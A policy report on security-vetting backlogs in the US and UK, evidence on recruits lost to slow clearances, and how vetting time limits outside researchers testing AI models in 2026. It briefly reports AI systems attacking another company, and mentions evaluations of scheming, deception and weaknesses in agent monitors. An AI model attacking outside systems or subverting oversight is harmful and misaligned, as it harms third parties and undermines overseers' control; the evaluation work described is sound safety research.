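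By the April to June quarter of 2026, the inventory had risen by more than half from its January low. The Performance Accountability Council gives two reasons. The first is a surge in requests from the military and other agencies, which were filling critical posts, hiring seasonal workers and moving existing posts to higher levels. The second is continuous vetting alerts that need an investigator. Open cases of this kind rose from 9,000 to 27,000 that quarter, an increase that accounts for about a third of the inventory's total growth since January.

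These cases may also explain most of the gap between the council's two totals for the quarter. Without them, the larger total would be about 125,000, close to the 121,000 in the main report.

Continuous vetting has therefore replaced one source of work with another. According to the council, it produces about 1.13 new alerts worth acting on per quarter for every hundred people enrolled. DCSA's director told the 2024 hearing that the agency had monitored more than 3.8 million people in the previous year. At that rate, monitoring them would produce about 43,000 alerts a quarter, though many would not need a full investigation.

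Investigations were still getting faster in mid-2026. But if the number of open cases rises by half and DCSA finishes no more cases each month than before, the wait will eventually rise by half too. The council treats this inventory as an early sign of future waits. An employer who needs someone cleared in 2027 should therefore not count on further improvement.

### Britain's two backlogs

Britain's recent vetting troubles began in October 2016, when the Ministry of Defence's vetting service, which was about to merge with the Foreign Office's to form UKSV, switched to a new computer system. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into national security vetting* (2018) found that 10 of the system's 13 essential functions had problems in the first week. In the first month, 93 percent of its automated checks against police records failed, and staff had to redo them by hand.

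The service finished 516 cases a day before the upgrade and averaged 313 over the next three months. Its open cases rose by only a quarter, from about 17,600 to almost 22,000, but at the slower rate the queue held about 70 working days' worth of cases, up from 34. Output recovered in January 2017, the month of the merger.

UKSV then had trouble keeping staff. More than 70 people resigned in 2017-18 from a workforce of about 500, and replacing one vetting officer took more than seven months. By July 2018 UKSV was completing nine in ten cases on time at the two common lower levels but only two in ten at Developed Vetting. It estimated that a Developed Vetting case took 32 times as much effort as a lower-level one. Developed Vetting made up a quarter of the open cases but, by that estimate, about nine-tenths of the work.

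The Cabinet Office estimated that slow vetting was costing the departments that used UKSV £17 million a year, the only official figure of its kind in the audit. The estimate comes from a business case for further vetting reforms, which the government had not yet formally approved. It covers inefficiency that the Cabinet Office blamed on the new computer system and does not measure how many recruits the government lost.

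To catch up, UKSV allowed some interviews by telephone and postponed about 2,600 Developed Vetting renewals by a year. The government postponed renewals again in 2019 and 2020. In 2021-22 the postponed cases came due just as hiring picked up after the pandemic, and requests for Developed Vetting rose by 57 percent. UKSV had not been recording which requests were renewals, so it did not foresee the full effect. It also started that year with 669 staff but needed 985 to meet the demand it expected.

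The result was a worse backlog than the first. According to the National Audit Office, the share of new Developed Vetting cases that took more than 180 days rose from less than 4 percent in 2019-20 to 30 percent between April and November 2022. These figures leave out time UKSV spent waiting for other organisations, so applicants waited even longer. Open Developed Vetting cases peaked at 14,600 in June 2022, which the auditors calculated was 9,900 more than if UKSV had been meeting its 95-day target.

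UKSV recovered partly by putting new applicants first. Between April and November 2022, the average time for new Developed Vetting cases fell from 177 days to 98, while the average for renewals rose from 190 to 255. The number of open cases fell by 2,900 from its peak, but 1,200 of those were renewals that UKSV had postponed again and will eventually have to process. Cancellations of Developed Vetting requests were 19 percent higher than in the same months of 2021, and UKSV said the usual reason was that the applicant had found another job. Cancellations shorten the queue, so a vetting body can appear to recover partly because applicants are withdrawing.

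In November 2022 UKSV was still completing only 54 percent of Developed Vetting cases within its target time, and 36 percent of lower-level ones. It did not expect to finish its wider reforms until 2024-25 at the earliest. Those figures are four years old, so they are not a reliable guide to current waiting times in Britain.

### Queues at an AI company

An AI company that vets a few dozen researchers a year can't use these figures to predict its own waits, but the same arithmetic applies. Its main difficulty is probably that requests arrive in bursts. Suppose a security officer can finish five checks a week and the company needs 100 a year. The year's checks would take her only 20 weeks, but if the company invites 30 researchers at once to test a new model, the last of them will wait six weeks.

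A company that relies on a single screening firm also runs the risk that OPM ran with USIS. Backlogs can also build up if the company introduces stricter checks just before a busy period, or if renewals all fall due together. A company can avoid some of these problems by estimating the hours of vetting work ahead of each planned test, allowing more hours for a researcher who has worked in four countries than for one who has never moved, and starting the longest checks first.

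## Judging the evidence that slow vetting loses technical recruits

Slow vetting almost certainly drives away some technical recruits, but there seems to be no reliable estimate of how many. To make one, an agency would need to know how many suitable people began vetting, how many withdrew, and how many of those would have withdrawn even if the decision had been quick.

The closest thing to a count of recruits lost to slow vetting is the 19 percent rise in cancelled Developed Vetting requests in Britain in 2022. But the queue was probably longer too, which would have increased cancellations even if each applicant was as patient as before. The figure also covers all occupations, so it provides little evidence about engineers or scientists in particular.

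### Testimony from officials

In February 2019 Brigadier General Dennis Crall, the Pentagon's deputy principal cyber adviser, told a House subcommittee that technology recruits stuck in the clearance process might "lose some interest", according to Defense One's *Security Clearance Delays Are Hurting the Pentagon's Tech Workforce*. The headline is stronger than the testimony, because Crall described something that could happen and gave no number of recruits who had left.

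Crall also blamed other problems. The hearing dealt with the Cyber Excepted Service, which lets the Defense Department hire technology staff outside the usual federal application system. The department wanted to hire thousands of specialists, but only five people were working full-time on introducing the scheme, and Crall wanted ten. He also thought the department offered too few internships with universities, according to the news site Route Fifty. He was asking for more hiring staff rather than more investigators, so he had little to gain by exaggerating the clearance problem. That makes his remark somewhat more credible, though it is still an impression.

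The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, went further in 2021. In *Technical Talent in Government*, a summary of one chapter of its final report, it concluded that slow clearances hindered every reform of government hiring. The summary gives no count of lost recruits either. The commission thought the biggest obstacle, ahead of clearances, was the belief, often correct, that technologists in government can't do meaningful work with modern tools.

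The commission supported that judgement by citing its staff's May 2019 conversations with two Pentagon bodies, the Defense Innovation Board and the Defense Digital Service. The best-known story about a technical recruit whom the government nearly lost also came from these two bodies, so the story and the commission's findings are not fully independent evidence.

### Two cases that are easy to misread

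The Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists inside the Pentagon, ran a contest that paid outsiders to find security flaws in Defense Department systems. A 17-year-old high-school student beat 600 other hackers by reporting 30 flaws, then asked for an internship. In *Fighting the Hiring Process Instead of Our Adversaries*, Brady, Carter and Ellsworth (2019) describe how the team spent eight months and about 200 working hours trying to hire him. The Defense Innovation Board published their account in its study of military software.

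Personnel staff twice rejected the student's résumé because they didn't think it qualified him for the necessary pay grade. He expanded it to five pages, and a specialist then put him in a grade that paid less than $16 an hour. The team wrote a memo showing how his experience matched the official criteria. The personnel office rejected the memo, although federal guidance encourages agencies to let technical experts rate applicants. When he was about to take a private-sector job, senior Pentagon leaders ordered the office to hire him, and it did so based on his original one-page résumé.

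Brady and colleagues never mention a security clearance, and personnel rules caused all the trouble they describe. But if the student had taken the other job, his would-be manager might have complained that she lost a brilliant hacker to slow government checks, and anyone collecting examples of clearance delays could have included his case.

The date of the conditional job offer helps separate delays in vetting from delays earlier in hiring. Vetting can't begin before that offer, so a candidate who left earlier can't have been driven away by waiting for a clearance, though she may have left because she expected a long wait. For example, the Defense Digital Service nearly lost a hacker while personnel staff were still grading his résumé.

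Counting everyone in a vetting queue as lost is also a mistake. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the acting director of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said about 250 people the agency had screened and hired were waiting for their clearances. The agency had lost about a third of its staff during the first year of the Trump administration, and in June 2026 the secretary of its parent department had promised to refill about 600 posts. If all 250 recruits were meant for those posts, more than two-fifths of the replacements were still being vetted.

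That is a serious delay for an agency so short of staff, but it doesn't show that anyone gave up. The 250 excludes recruits who had already started work and any who had withdrawn. A fall to 150 by the spring could mean that clearances are coming through or that recruits are leaving. To tell which, CISA would have to publish how many people it has hired, how many have started and how many have withdrawn.

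### Surveys of recruiters and candidates

In 2012, 48 percent of hiring managers told ClearanceJobs that they had lost good candidates because clearances took too long. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported the figure in *Managers Think It Still Takes Too Long to Get Security Clearances*. The figure doesn't measure what share of candidates withdrew. If 100 managers each had 20 candidates in vetting and 48 managers lost candidates, the survey result would be 48 percent whether those managers lost one candidate each (2.4 percent of all candidates) or five each (12 percent).

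ClearanceJobs also has a commercial interest in the survey's result. It runs a job site where employers find people who already have a clearance, and employers have more reason to use it if they think new clearances take too long. The managers may still have answered honestly, but the survey is fourteen years old. Waits grew several times longer between fiscal 2014 and 2018, so the share of managers who lost someone may have been higher in those years.

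The 48 percent figure leaves out any suitable specialists who never got an offer because they lacked a clearance. In the same survey, 56 percent of managers looked for people who already had a clearance when filling jobs that required one, and 17 percent recruited nobody else. This could matter a lot for AI safety researchers, since most work outside government and have probably never needed a clearance.

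Kuzminski, Grogan and Pouchet (2023) surveyed about 124 people interested in national security careers and held focus groups in early 2022 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Some participants had taken private-sector jobs while waiting for a clearance because they had student debts and could not go that long without a salary. One student accepted a summer internship and rented housing in Washington but could not start because the clearance was late. Another candidate waited more than two years after taking part in two government-sponsored fellowships abroad.

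These accounts are better evidence than a manager's guess about why someone left, because they come from the people who made the decision. They also fit the idea that foreign ties slow a case. One federal employee with family and friends abroad almost chose the private sector because of the clearance process. But the study was not limited to technical recruits, and CNAS did not count how many participants had withdrawn. People with a bad experience may also have been more willing to join a focus group about government hiring.

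### People who cannot apply or choose not to

Some of the loss comes from the rules about who may hold a clearance, and faster vetting would not reduce it. The clearest example is in the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of Its Next Generation Cyber Initiative* (2015), which included interviews with more than 50 FBI officials. One human resources official said that a recruiting event might attract 5,000 interested people, of whom about 2,000 met the FBI's eligibility criteria and about two were eventually hired.

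Slow vetting can explain at most part of the drop from 5,000 people to two. The official said the first 3,000 dropped out because they were ineligible, and he did not say why the number then fell from 2,000 to two. The FBI could not have hired 2,000 people from one event however quickly it vetted them, and many must have lost out to better applicants or lost interest. The numbers are also one man's round figures, and they describe FBI hiring in general, including special agents.

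A second FBI official told the auditors that the bureau lost a significant number of potentially interested people because of its extensive background check and other requirements. Applicants had to be US citizens and, at the time, could not have used marijuana in the previous three years or any other illegal drug in the previous ten. The auditors concluded that the FBI's background investigation, which included a drug test and a polygraph, excluded many candidates who had the right education.

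LawAI argued that drug rules may disqualify some AI specialists and discourage others from applying, especially in places such as Silicon Valley where drug use is more common. It worded this cautiously and did not estimate how many people are affected. The effect of the citizenship rule is more certain, because applicants cannot overcome it by waiting longer.

People who never apply are the hardest to study because they leave no record. A researcher who smoked marijuana last year may read the rules and decide not to apply, though she might be wrong about her chances, since few things automatically rule out a clearance. Surveys of applicants don't include her, and neither does the CNAS study if she had never considered working for the government.

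An AI company can avoid much of this loss by not copying government rules it doesn't need, such as those on citizenship and marijuana. But some researchers may still stay away if the form looks like a clearance questionnaire, so the company should say at the start what it will check and what would lead it to refuse someone.

### Whether slow offers lose the best candidates

Better evidence on the effect of delay comes from ordinary company hiring, where researchers have compared quick offers with slow ones. Becker, Connolly and Slaughter (2010), in *The effect of job offer timing on offer acceptance, performance, and turnover*, examined the records of 906 student and 2,106 experienced job candidates at one large company. In both groups, candidates were more likely to accept an offer that came sooner after the interview. Acceptance fell noticeably between the second and third week among experienced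 candidates, and between the third and fourth among students.

The company did not assign quick offers at random. Managers may have moved fastest for the candidates who seemed keenest, and those people would have been more likely to accept anyway. If so, the study overstates the effect of speed. But its sample is large, and it records what people did rather than what they said they would do.

A study of students looking for jobs suggests that slow employers may lose the strongest candidates first. Rynes, Bretz and Gerhart (1990), in *The Importance of Recruitment in Job Choice*, interviewed 41 students at one US university twice during a single hiring season, about two months apart. Of these, 39 named at least one employer that had been very slow to respond. Of the 28 students who turned down an invitation to visit an employer, 20 did so because it had come too late. Nine students, without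 being asked about delays, said that a slow response had put them off an employer they had once favoured. These nine had more job offers than the rest.

Students with higher grades were also more likely to say that delays had made them less willing to take a job. The correlation was 0.34, so grades accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in their answers (0.34 squared). The interviews suggest that this was because students with few offers tended to assume a silent employer had rejected them, whereas those with many tended to blame the employer. One man with eight offers took a slow reply to mean the company was "administratively inept". A few students were more forgiving, in some cases because the employer had warned them about the delay.

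These results are fragile because they come from only 41 students, whom university careers staff picked to be as varied as possible. Rynes and colleagues also tested many possible relationships, so some of those they found may be due to chance.

The company records give some reason to doubt that the best candidates leave first. If delay had driven them away, the people who accepted late offers should have been weaker employees on average. But Becker and colleagues found no difference in performance ratings or turnover between those hired after quick and slow offers. Managers' ratings are crude, however, and might not pick up a small difference. They also don't cover the candidates who declined, because the company never saw them work.

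Earlier studies disagreed about whether delay matters. Rynes and colleagues describe a 1975 study of hiring records by Arvey and colleagues, who found that delays shrank the pool of applicants, particularly among minorities. Two studies from the 1980s found no harm from delay. One relied on the views of recruitment administrators rather than applicants, and the other lost many of its participants before it ended. Those who dropped out may well have been the ones who found jobs quickly, so the second study is weak evidence that delay is harmless.

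Delay probably makes recruits less likely to accept an offer, and the claim that it drives away the best people first is plausible but unproven. These findings are harder to apply to clearances, because the job seekers in these studies were mostly waiting for an offer, while a clearance applicant already has a conditional one. That gives her a reason to be patient, but her wait may last many months instead of a few weeks.

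The waits in these studies are closer to those at an AI company whose checks take two or three weeks. But an outside researcher who wants to test a model usually keeps her job while she waits, so she doesn't have to choose between two employers and may spend the time on another project. The company could then lose her for that test but still work with her on a later one.

### Scientists facing security checks

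After the attacks of September 2001, the US government ran extra security checks, known as Visas Mantis, on foreign science students and scholars whose work involved sensitive technology. GAO found that a check took an average of 67 days in a sample from spring 2003, and only about 15 days by late 2004. These figures measure the delay but not how many scientists the country lost because of it. A student may have chosen a British or Australian university in 2003 because she feared a long wait, feared a refusal, felt unwelcome in the United States or received a better scholarship. Researchers could test how much the delay mattered by checking whether fewer admitted students from the affected fields and countries went elsewhere once the checks became faster.

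US laws of 2001 and 2002 restricted who could handle anthrax, Ebola and other listed pathogens, and required a government risk assessment of each person with access. Dias and colleagues (2010), whose results Morse (2015) reports in *Pathogen Security*, compared papers on anthrax and Ebola with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. Papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola, but also from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella*. Relative to *Klebsiella*, productivity fell by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. But vetting was only one of the new burdens, which also included inventories, inspections and stricter security, and Morse points out that the study did not allow for the rising cost of animal experiments or for changes in the kind of research. The total number of papers on both agents rose as funding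 grew. More than one prominent scientist publicly left the field rather than comply. Many newcomers also joined and then left, though some of them may have been students who had finished their degrees.

### The case that other causes matter more

The pathogen researchers seem to have objected to other rules more than to vetting. In one survey Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they considered the risk assessment of individuals the most effective part of the rules. In another, the main complaints were about money, time-consuming paperwork, tedious inventories of samples and barriers to working with foreigners. Vetting therefore probably did not cause most departures from this field.

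Pay is the most obvious rival explanation in government hiring. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* (2026) argues that pay for leading AI specialists is so far above federal limits that no recruiting scheme can fully succeed without higher salaries. The group campaigns for a special pay scale, so it has reason to stress the point, but officials have said similar things. The head of the FBI's cyber division acknowledged that the bureau could not match private-sector pay for computer scientists. In January 2015, 52 of its 134 computer scientist posts were vacant. FBI officials also blamed budget cuts and a government-wide hiring freeze, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, and better vetting would not have fixed either.

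Personnel offices can also take months before vetting begins. Even the faster methods of federal hiring routinely take three to six months, according to LawAI, and hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI specialist. The Pentagon's teenage hacker ran into this problem. Some of the faster methods also have legal limits. One lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits but not from for-profit companies, which rules out the leading AI developers.

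Conflict-of-interest rules are a particular obstacle for people from those companies. Many hold shares or stock options in their employer and may have to sell them before advising the government on AI. Someone who joins for three months could give up an investment worth far more than her government salary, then face restrictions on her later work. LawAI treats this as a separate barrier from clearances. Faster clearance would not help recruit a specialist who refuses to sell her shares.

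All these obstacles affect more people than the wait for a clearance does. Anyone considering a government post can compare its salary with their current pay, but only people who have accepted a conditional offer enter the vetting queue. The government therefore probably loses more technical recruits to pay and slow personnel offices combined than to slow vetting. No one has measured this, but it fits the order in which candidates meet the obstacles and what most of the officials said.

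Faster vetting could still keep more than a few recruits, because the causes of losses reinforce one another. The people with debts in the CNAS focus groups had been willing to work for a government salary, but they could not afford to wait a long time without one. Such a person might truthfully say in an exit interview that she left for money, even though she would have stayed if her clearance had come through in a month.

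CNAS also asked people to choose between a government job and a similar private one at twice the salary. The 122 who answered split evenly. In later discussions, people who had chosen the private job said pay was not their only reason. Some had also considered the trouble they expected from the government, including a gap between offer and start date that could last years. Their answers therefore partly reflected a dislike of waiting. The even split also suggests that many people interested in public service would accept a considerable pay cut. However, giving up half a salary is easier in a survey than in a real job decision, and a leading AI researcher might have to give up much more than half.

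Federal pay limits and hiring freezes don't apply to outside researchers at an AI company, but causes other than slow vetting could still drive them away. A researcher might turn down access because the company offers no payment, insists on controlling what she publishes, or takes two months to agree on a contract. Someone who works for a competing developer may have a conflict of interest that no background check can resolve. A company should find out whether it is losing researchers to these problems before it spends money on faster vetting.

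### Data that would separate the causes

US agencies have not been collecting the necessary information consistently. In *National Security Employment*, a RAND study of how candidates experience vetting, Stebbins, Girven and Ryan (2023) recommended that the government develop measures for every phase, from before candidates apply until after they start work, and standardise its data collection.

The most useful starting point would be a dated record of each candidate's progress, including the conditional offer and any withdrawal. Agencies should also ask all candidates who withdraw about competing offers and whether they would have stayed if the decision had come sooner. Someone other than the hiring manager should ask, because candidates who hope to apply again may not want to criticise the person who might hire them.

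Vetting dates and reasons for withdrawal would not be enough to show whether slow vetting loses recruits, because people with long waits differ from people with short ones. Those with foreign ties or complicated careers tend to wait longer, and they may also have more job offers. If they do, a simple comparison of withdrawal rates would count withdrawals caused by other offers as losses from slow vetting.

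A better method would be to compare withdrawal rates for similar jobs that do and don't require a clearance, before and during a backlog. Suppose an agency hires programmers at the same pay for both kinds of job. Before the backlog, 10 percent of candidates withdraw from the jobs that don't require a clearance and 15 percent from those that do. During the backlog, the shares are 12 and 30 percent. The withdrawal rate rises by 2 points for the jobs that don't require a clearance, presumably because the job market improved, and by 15 points for those that do. The difference of 13 points is a reasonable estimate of the effect of the longer wait, if nothing else changed for just one of the groups. The US backlog of 2014 to 2018 and the British one of 2021 to 2022 would both have suited such a study.

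Studying people who never apply requires a different approach. Researchers could show AI specialists descriptions of the same post, randomly and independently varying the salary, the length of the wait and the rules on drug use. They could then estimate how much extra pay would make up for another three months of waiting. If they varied only the salary, as CNAS did, they could not tell how much of the answer was due to the expected delay. The answers would still be hypothetical, so it would be worth checking them against how people respond to real offers.

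An AI company that invites 30 outside researchers a year has too few cases for most of these methods. If three of them withdraw, the rate is 10 percent, but the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent. The company would learn more by calling all three to ask why they withdrew. It should also call the people who ignored its invitation, since they may have decided against applying when they saw the form.

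## Comparing vetting times with the time outside researchers get with AI models

A company that wants outsiders to test an AI model before release needs their results before it decides whether to release it. A three-week security check would be a minor nuisance in ordinary hiring, but it could prevent an outsider from testing the model at all.

### How long outside testers get

Companies have given outside evaluators between no access before release and more than 20 business days, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic gave a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, and to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. METR had access to GPT-5 for the four weeks before its release in August 2025.

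The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that AI companies can sign, calls for more time than many testers have had. Charnock and colleagues report that it treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. A company could meet that figure and still leave a researcher with very little time. If it counts the 20 days from when her organisation gets access, and her security vetting takes 15 of them, she has five left.

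Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious faults. Longer access lets them build tests for the particular model, but the company may change the model so much during the 20 days that the results no longer apply to the version it releases.

Testers may also have to write up their findings before the model comes out. METR published its summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on their launch days, June 26 and September 22, 2026. METR's public list of its work gives those dates but not how long either test lasted. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol post, according to METR (2026), so drafting and approval presumably took some of the time before release.

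Some tests don't depend on a release date. In two exercises that METR reported in 2026, one or two people spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. METR's assessment of internal models at four companies ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026, and METR intends to repeat it. A researcher who misses one round because of slow vetting can join the next.

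### Windows and checks on one timeline

The table shows how much time a new researcher would have left if her check began on the day access opened. The check lengths are illustrative, though eight months is about the average that contractors waited for a first Top Secret clearance in mid-2026. The six-week and four-month rows match two placements at OpenAI.

| Kind of access | Three-day check | Three-week check | Eight-month check |
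|---|---|---|---|
| One-week test | 4 days | None | None |
| Four-week test | 25 days | 7 days | None |
| Six-week placement | 39 days | 21 days | None |
| Four-month placement | Nearly 4 months | Just over 3 months | None |
| Year-long placement | Nearly 12 months | Just over 11 months | 4 months |
| Standing programme | Everything after day 3 | Everything after week 3 | Everything after month 8 |

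For a one-week test, a company can use only people it has already vetted or can vet in a few days. Even a three-day check is too slow if the researcher's experiments take five days to run. In a four-week test, a newcomer who passes a three-week check has one week left, enough for a basic look at the model.

Newcomers who need an eight-month check would miss every access period shorter than the year-long placement, and two-thirds of the placement itself. A standing programme eventually admits everyone who passes, but they miss every model the company tests during those eight months. If the check is a US clearance, non-citizens can't take part in any of these.

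A company can reduce the loss by starting the check before the test opens. The researcher then loses only the days the check continues after the opening. With 15 days' notice, a three-week check runs six days into a one-week test and leaves her one day. She would need three weeks' notice to get the whole week, but a company still changing its model may not know its release date that far ahead.

A slow check can also weaken a test even if everyone eventually passes. Suppose an organisation assigns five people to a test of 20 business days, or 100 person-days of work. If two of them are new to the company and need 15 business days to pass the check, the team loses 30 person-days. If one of the two is the team's only biologist, the tests for biological risks get one week instead of four.

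### The placements that began in late 2026

AI companies have recently begun to let outside researchers work inside them for longer periods, as they promised after a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also pointed out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that some of the worst risks may arise then.

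Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed with his own promise, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates to September 12. By October 15, a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, who worked in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

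METR published its first findings from this arrangement three weeks later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

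On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes plans for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

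METR plans to carry out two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. The second will test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

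These placements give more access than a week with a finished model, but less than Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could see OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

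### How the companies screen embedded researchers

Under the terms Transluce has published, OpenAI must review and approve each embedded Transluce researcher before the pilot, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce does not specify the checks or how long they take. It announced the pilot on November 13, so a check begun that day would have had about three weeks to finish before the work started. OpenAI may have started checks earlier, while the two organisations were still negotiating.

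In the METR placement, at most about six weeks passed between Anthropic's promise and the start of METR's access. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so Anthropic may have known some of the team. Unless the checks began long before the promises, neither company could have put new people through anything like an eight-month clearance.

OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors also cover disclosure of conflicts, cool-off periods and a secure on-site environment. Working on site could delay foreign researchers, who may need a visa even if OpenAI approves them quickly.

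OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* describes company screening in more detail, though its rules are for subcontractors and may not apply to evaluators. The subcontractor must name its staff at least 15 days before the work starts. It must verify each person's identity to a strict US federal standard, confirm past jobs and education where the law allows, and check sanctions and export-control lists. It must also search criminal records everywhere the person has lived or worked in the past seven years, or for as much of that time as the law permits. OpenAI can ask for further checks.

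Vetting under rules like these would take longer for people who have lived in several countries. Suppose each country has an 80 percent chance of returning a criminal record check within 15 days, and the countries' delays are independent. Someone who has lived in four countries then has only a 41 percent chance (0.8 to the fourth power) of getting every check back within 15 days, and could miss the start even with a clean record.

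The subcontractor rules also exclude some people regardless of their records. Firms may not recruit staff for this work from places that are under comprehensive sanctions, in active armed conflict, or under the US State Department's highest travel warning. Staff can't do similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees in writing. If OpenAI applied that rule to evaluators, METR might need separate teams for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be difficult in a field with so few specialists.

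### Qualifying for a restricted model

Outside researchers may also want to use a restricted model for their own studies without joining a placement. Companies sometimes open a model to selected partners first. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes how, at the US government's request, the company launched the GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 with a preview for a small group of "trusted partners". It told the government who was taking part and planned a general release within weeks. A researcher who needed a three-week check to join such a preview might have got in only shortly before everyone else.

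The US government also influences who gets early access. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, officials use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". They then ask participating developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order because it sets no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

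Without criteria, an applicant can't tell whether the obstacle is her nationality, her employer, her project or that nobody has considered her. The federation wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what each partner does. That would help some organisations, but early access under the order is mainly for firms that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, so independent safety researchers might still not qualify.

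Published criteria would be more useful if companies also said how long they take to respond. A researcher who knows that a company answers within ten business days can decide whether to apply for a four-week test. She also needs to know whether an approval covers only her or her whole organisation, and whether it lasts beyond one model. If it lapses after each test, she has to wait again each time.

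Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows how a company could make its access decisions easier to judge. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, and Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If it also published the date of each request and answer, other researchers could see how long they might have to wait.

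### Who ends up doing the research

A few organisations already do much of the outside testing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists at least a dozen evaluations that METR has carried out with OpenAI or Anthropic since March 2023. METR is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, and its team at Anthropic was the first to get employee-like access there. Apollo Research had also worked with OpenAI before its placement.

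Slow vetting probably strengthens this pattern, because a company that has a week to test a model will naturally call people it has already checked. Those people gain experience and become the obvious choice next time, while newcomers don't get a first test. If the company starts vetting people only after inviting them to a short test, a capable newcomer could repeatedly fail to qualify in time.

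Vetting can't be the whole explanation. Companies also have good reason to use experienced evaluators, and newcomers may not be able to afford the work. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for its pilot. METR can work unpaid partly because it secured funding commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. A university group without similar funding might have to turn down a four-month placement even if it passed every check on the first day.

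Government secrecy could further limit which researchers can take part. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the standards behind the classified tests. Using these centres should save time because they already have secure facilities and working relationships with the agencies. But it would exclude foreign nationals from this part of the work, since only US citizens can hold a clearance.

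Reliance on a few organisations also makes it harder to find evaluators whom everyone trusts. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing groups too close to the top AI companies. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to a man who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that he joined after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from the leading AI companies.

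Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former company employees are well suited to evaluating models. The people who know most about these systems have often worked with the companies that build them, so a strict conflict-of-interest check may remove some of the best evaluators. Slow vetting of the remaining candidates would make those evaluators harder to replace.

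Independent replication is also harder, because researchers outside the original test often can't examine the same model. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes as it works towards an answer. A team with only the public model can repeat some of METR's experiments but can't check results that depend on that extra access.

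Replication may also come too late to be useful. A researcher who started an eight-month replication when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 would finish in late February 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol less than three months after GPT-5.6 Sol, so her results would describe an older model. They could still show whether the original method was sound, but only if OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol available to her.

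Even when vetting is quick, publication limits can prevent replication, because other researchers can't repeat an experiment if they don't know what it was. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research is not allowed to publish what OpenAI employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

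### Whether vetting is the main obstacle

If security vetting took no time, new researchers could join short tests, and researchers with complicated histories would no longer start late. But many of the best-documented restrictions on outside researchers' access in 2026 would remain.

AISI, for example, lost early access in September 2026. The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to Politico's sources (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

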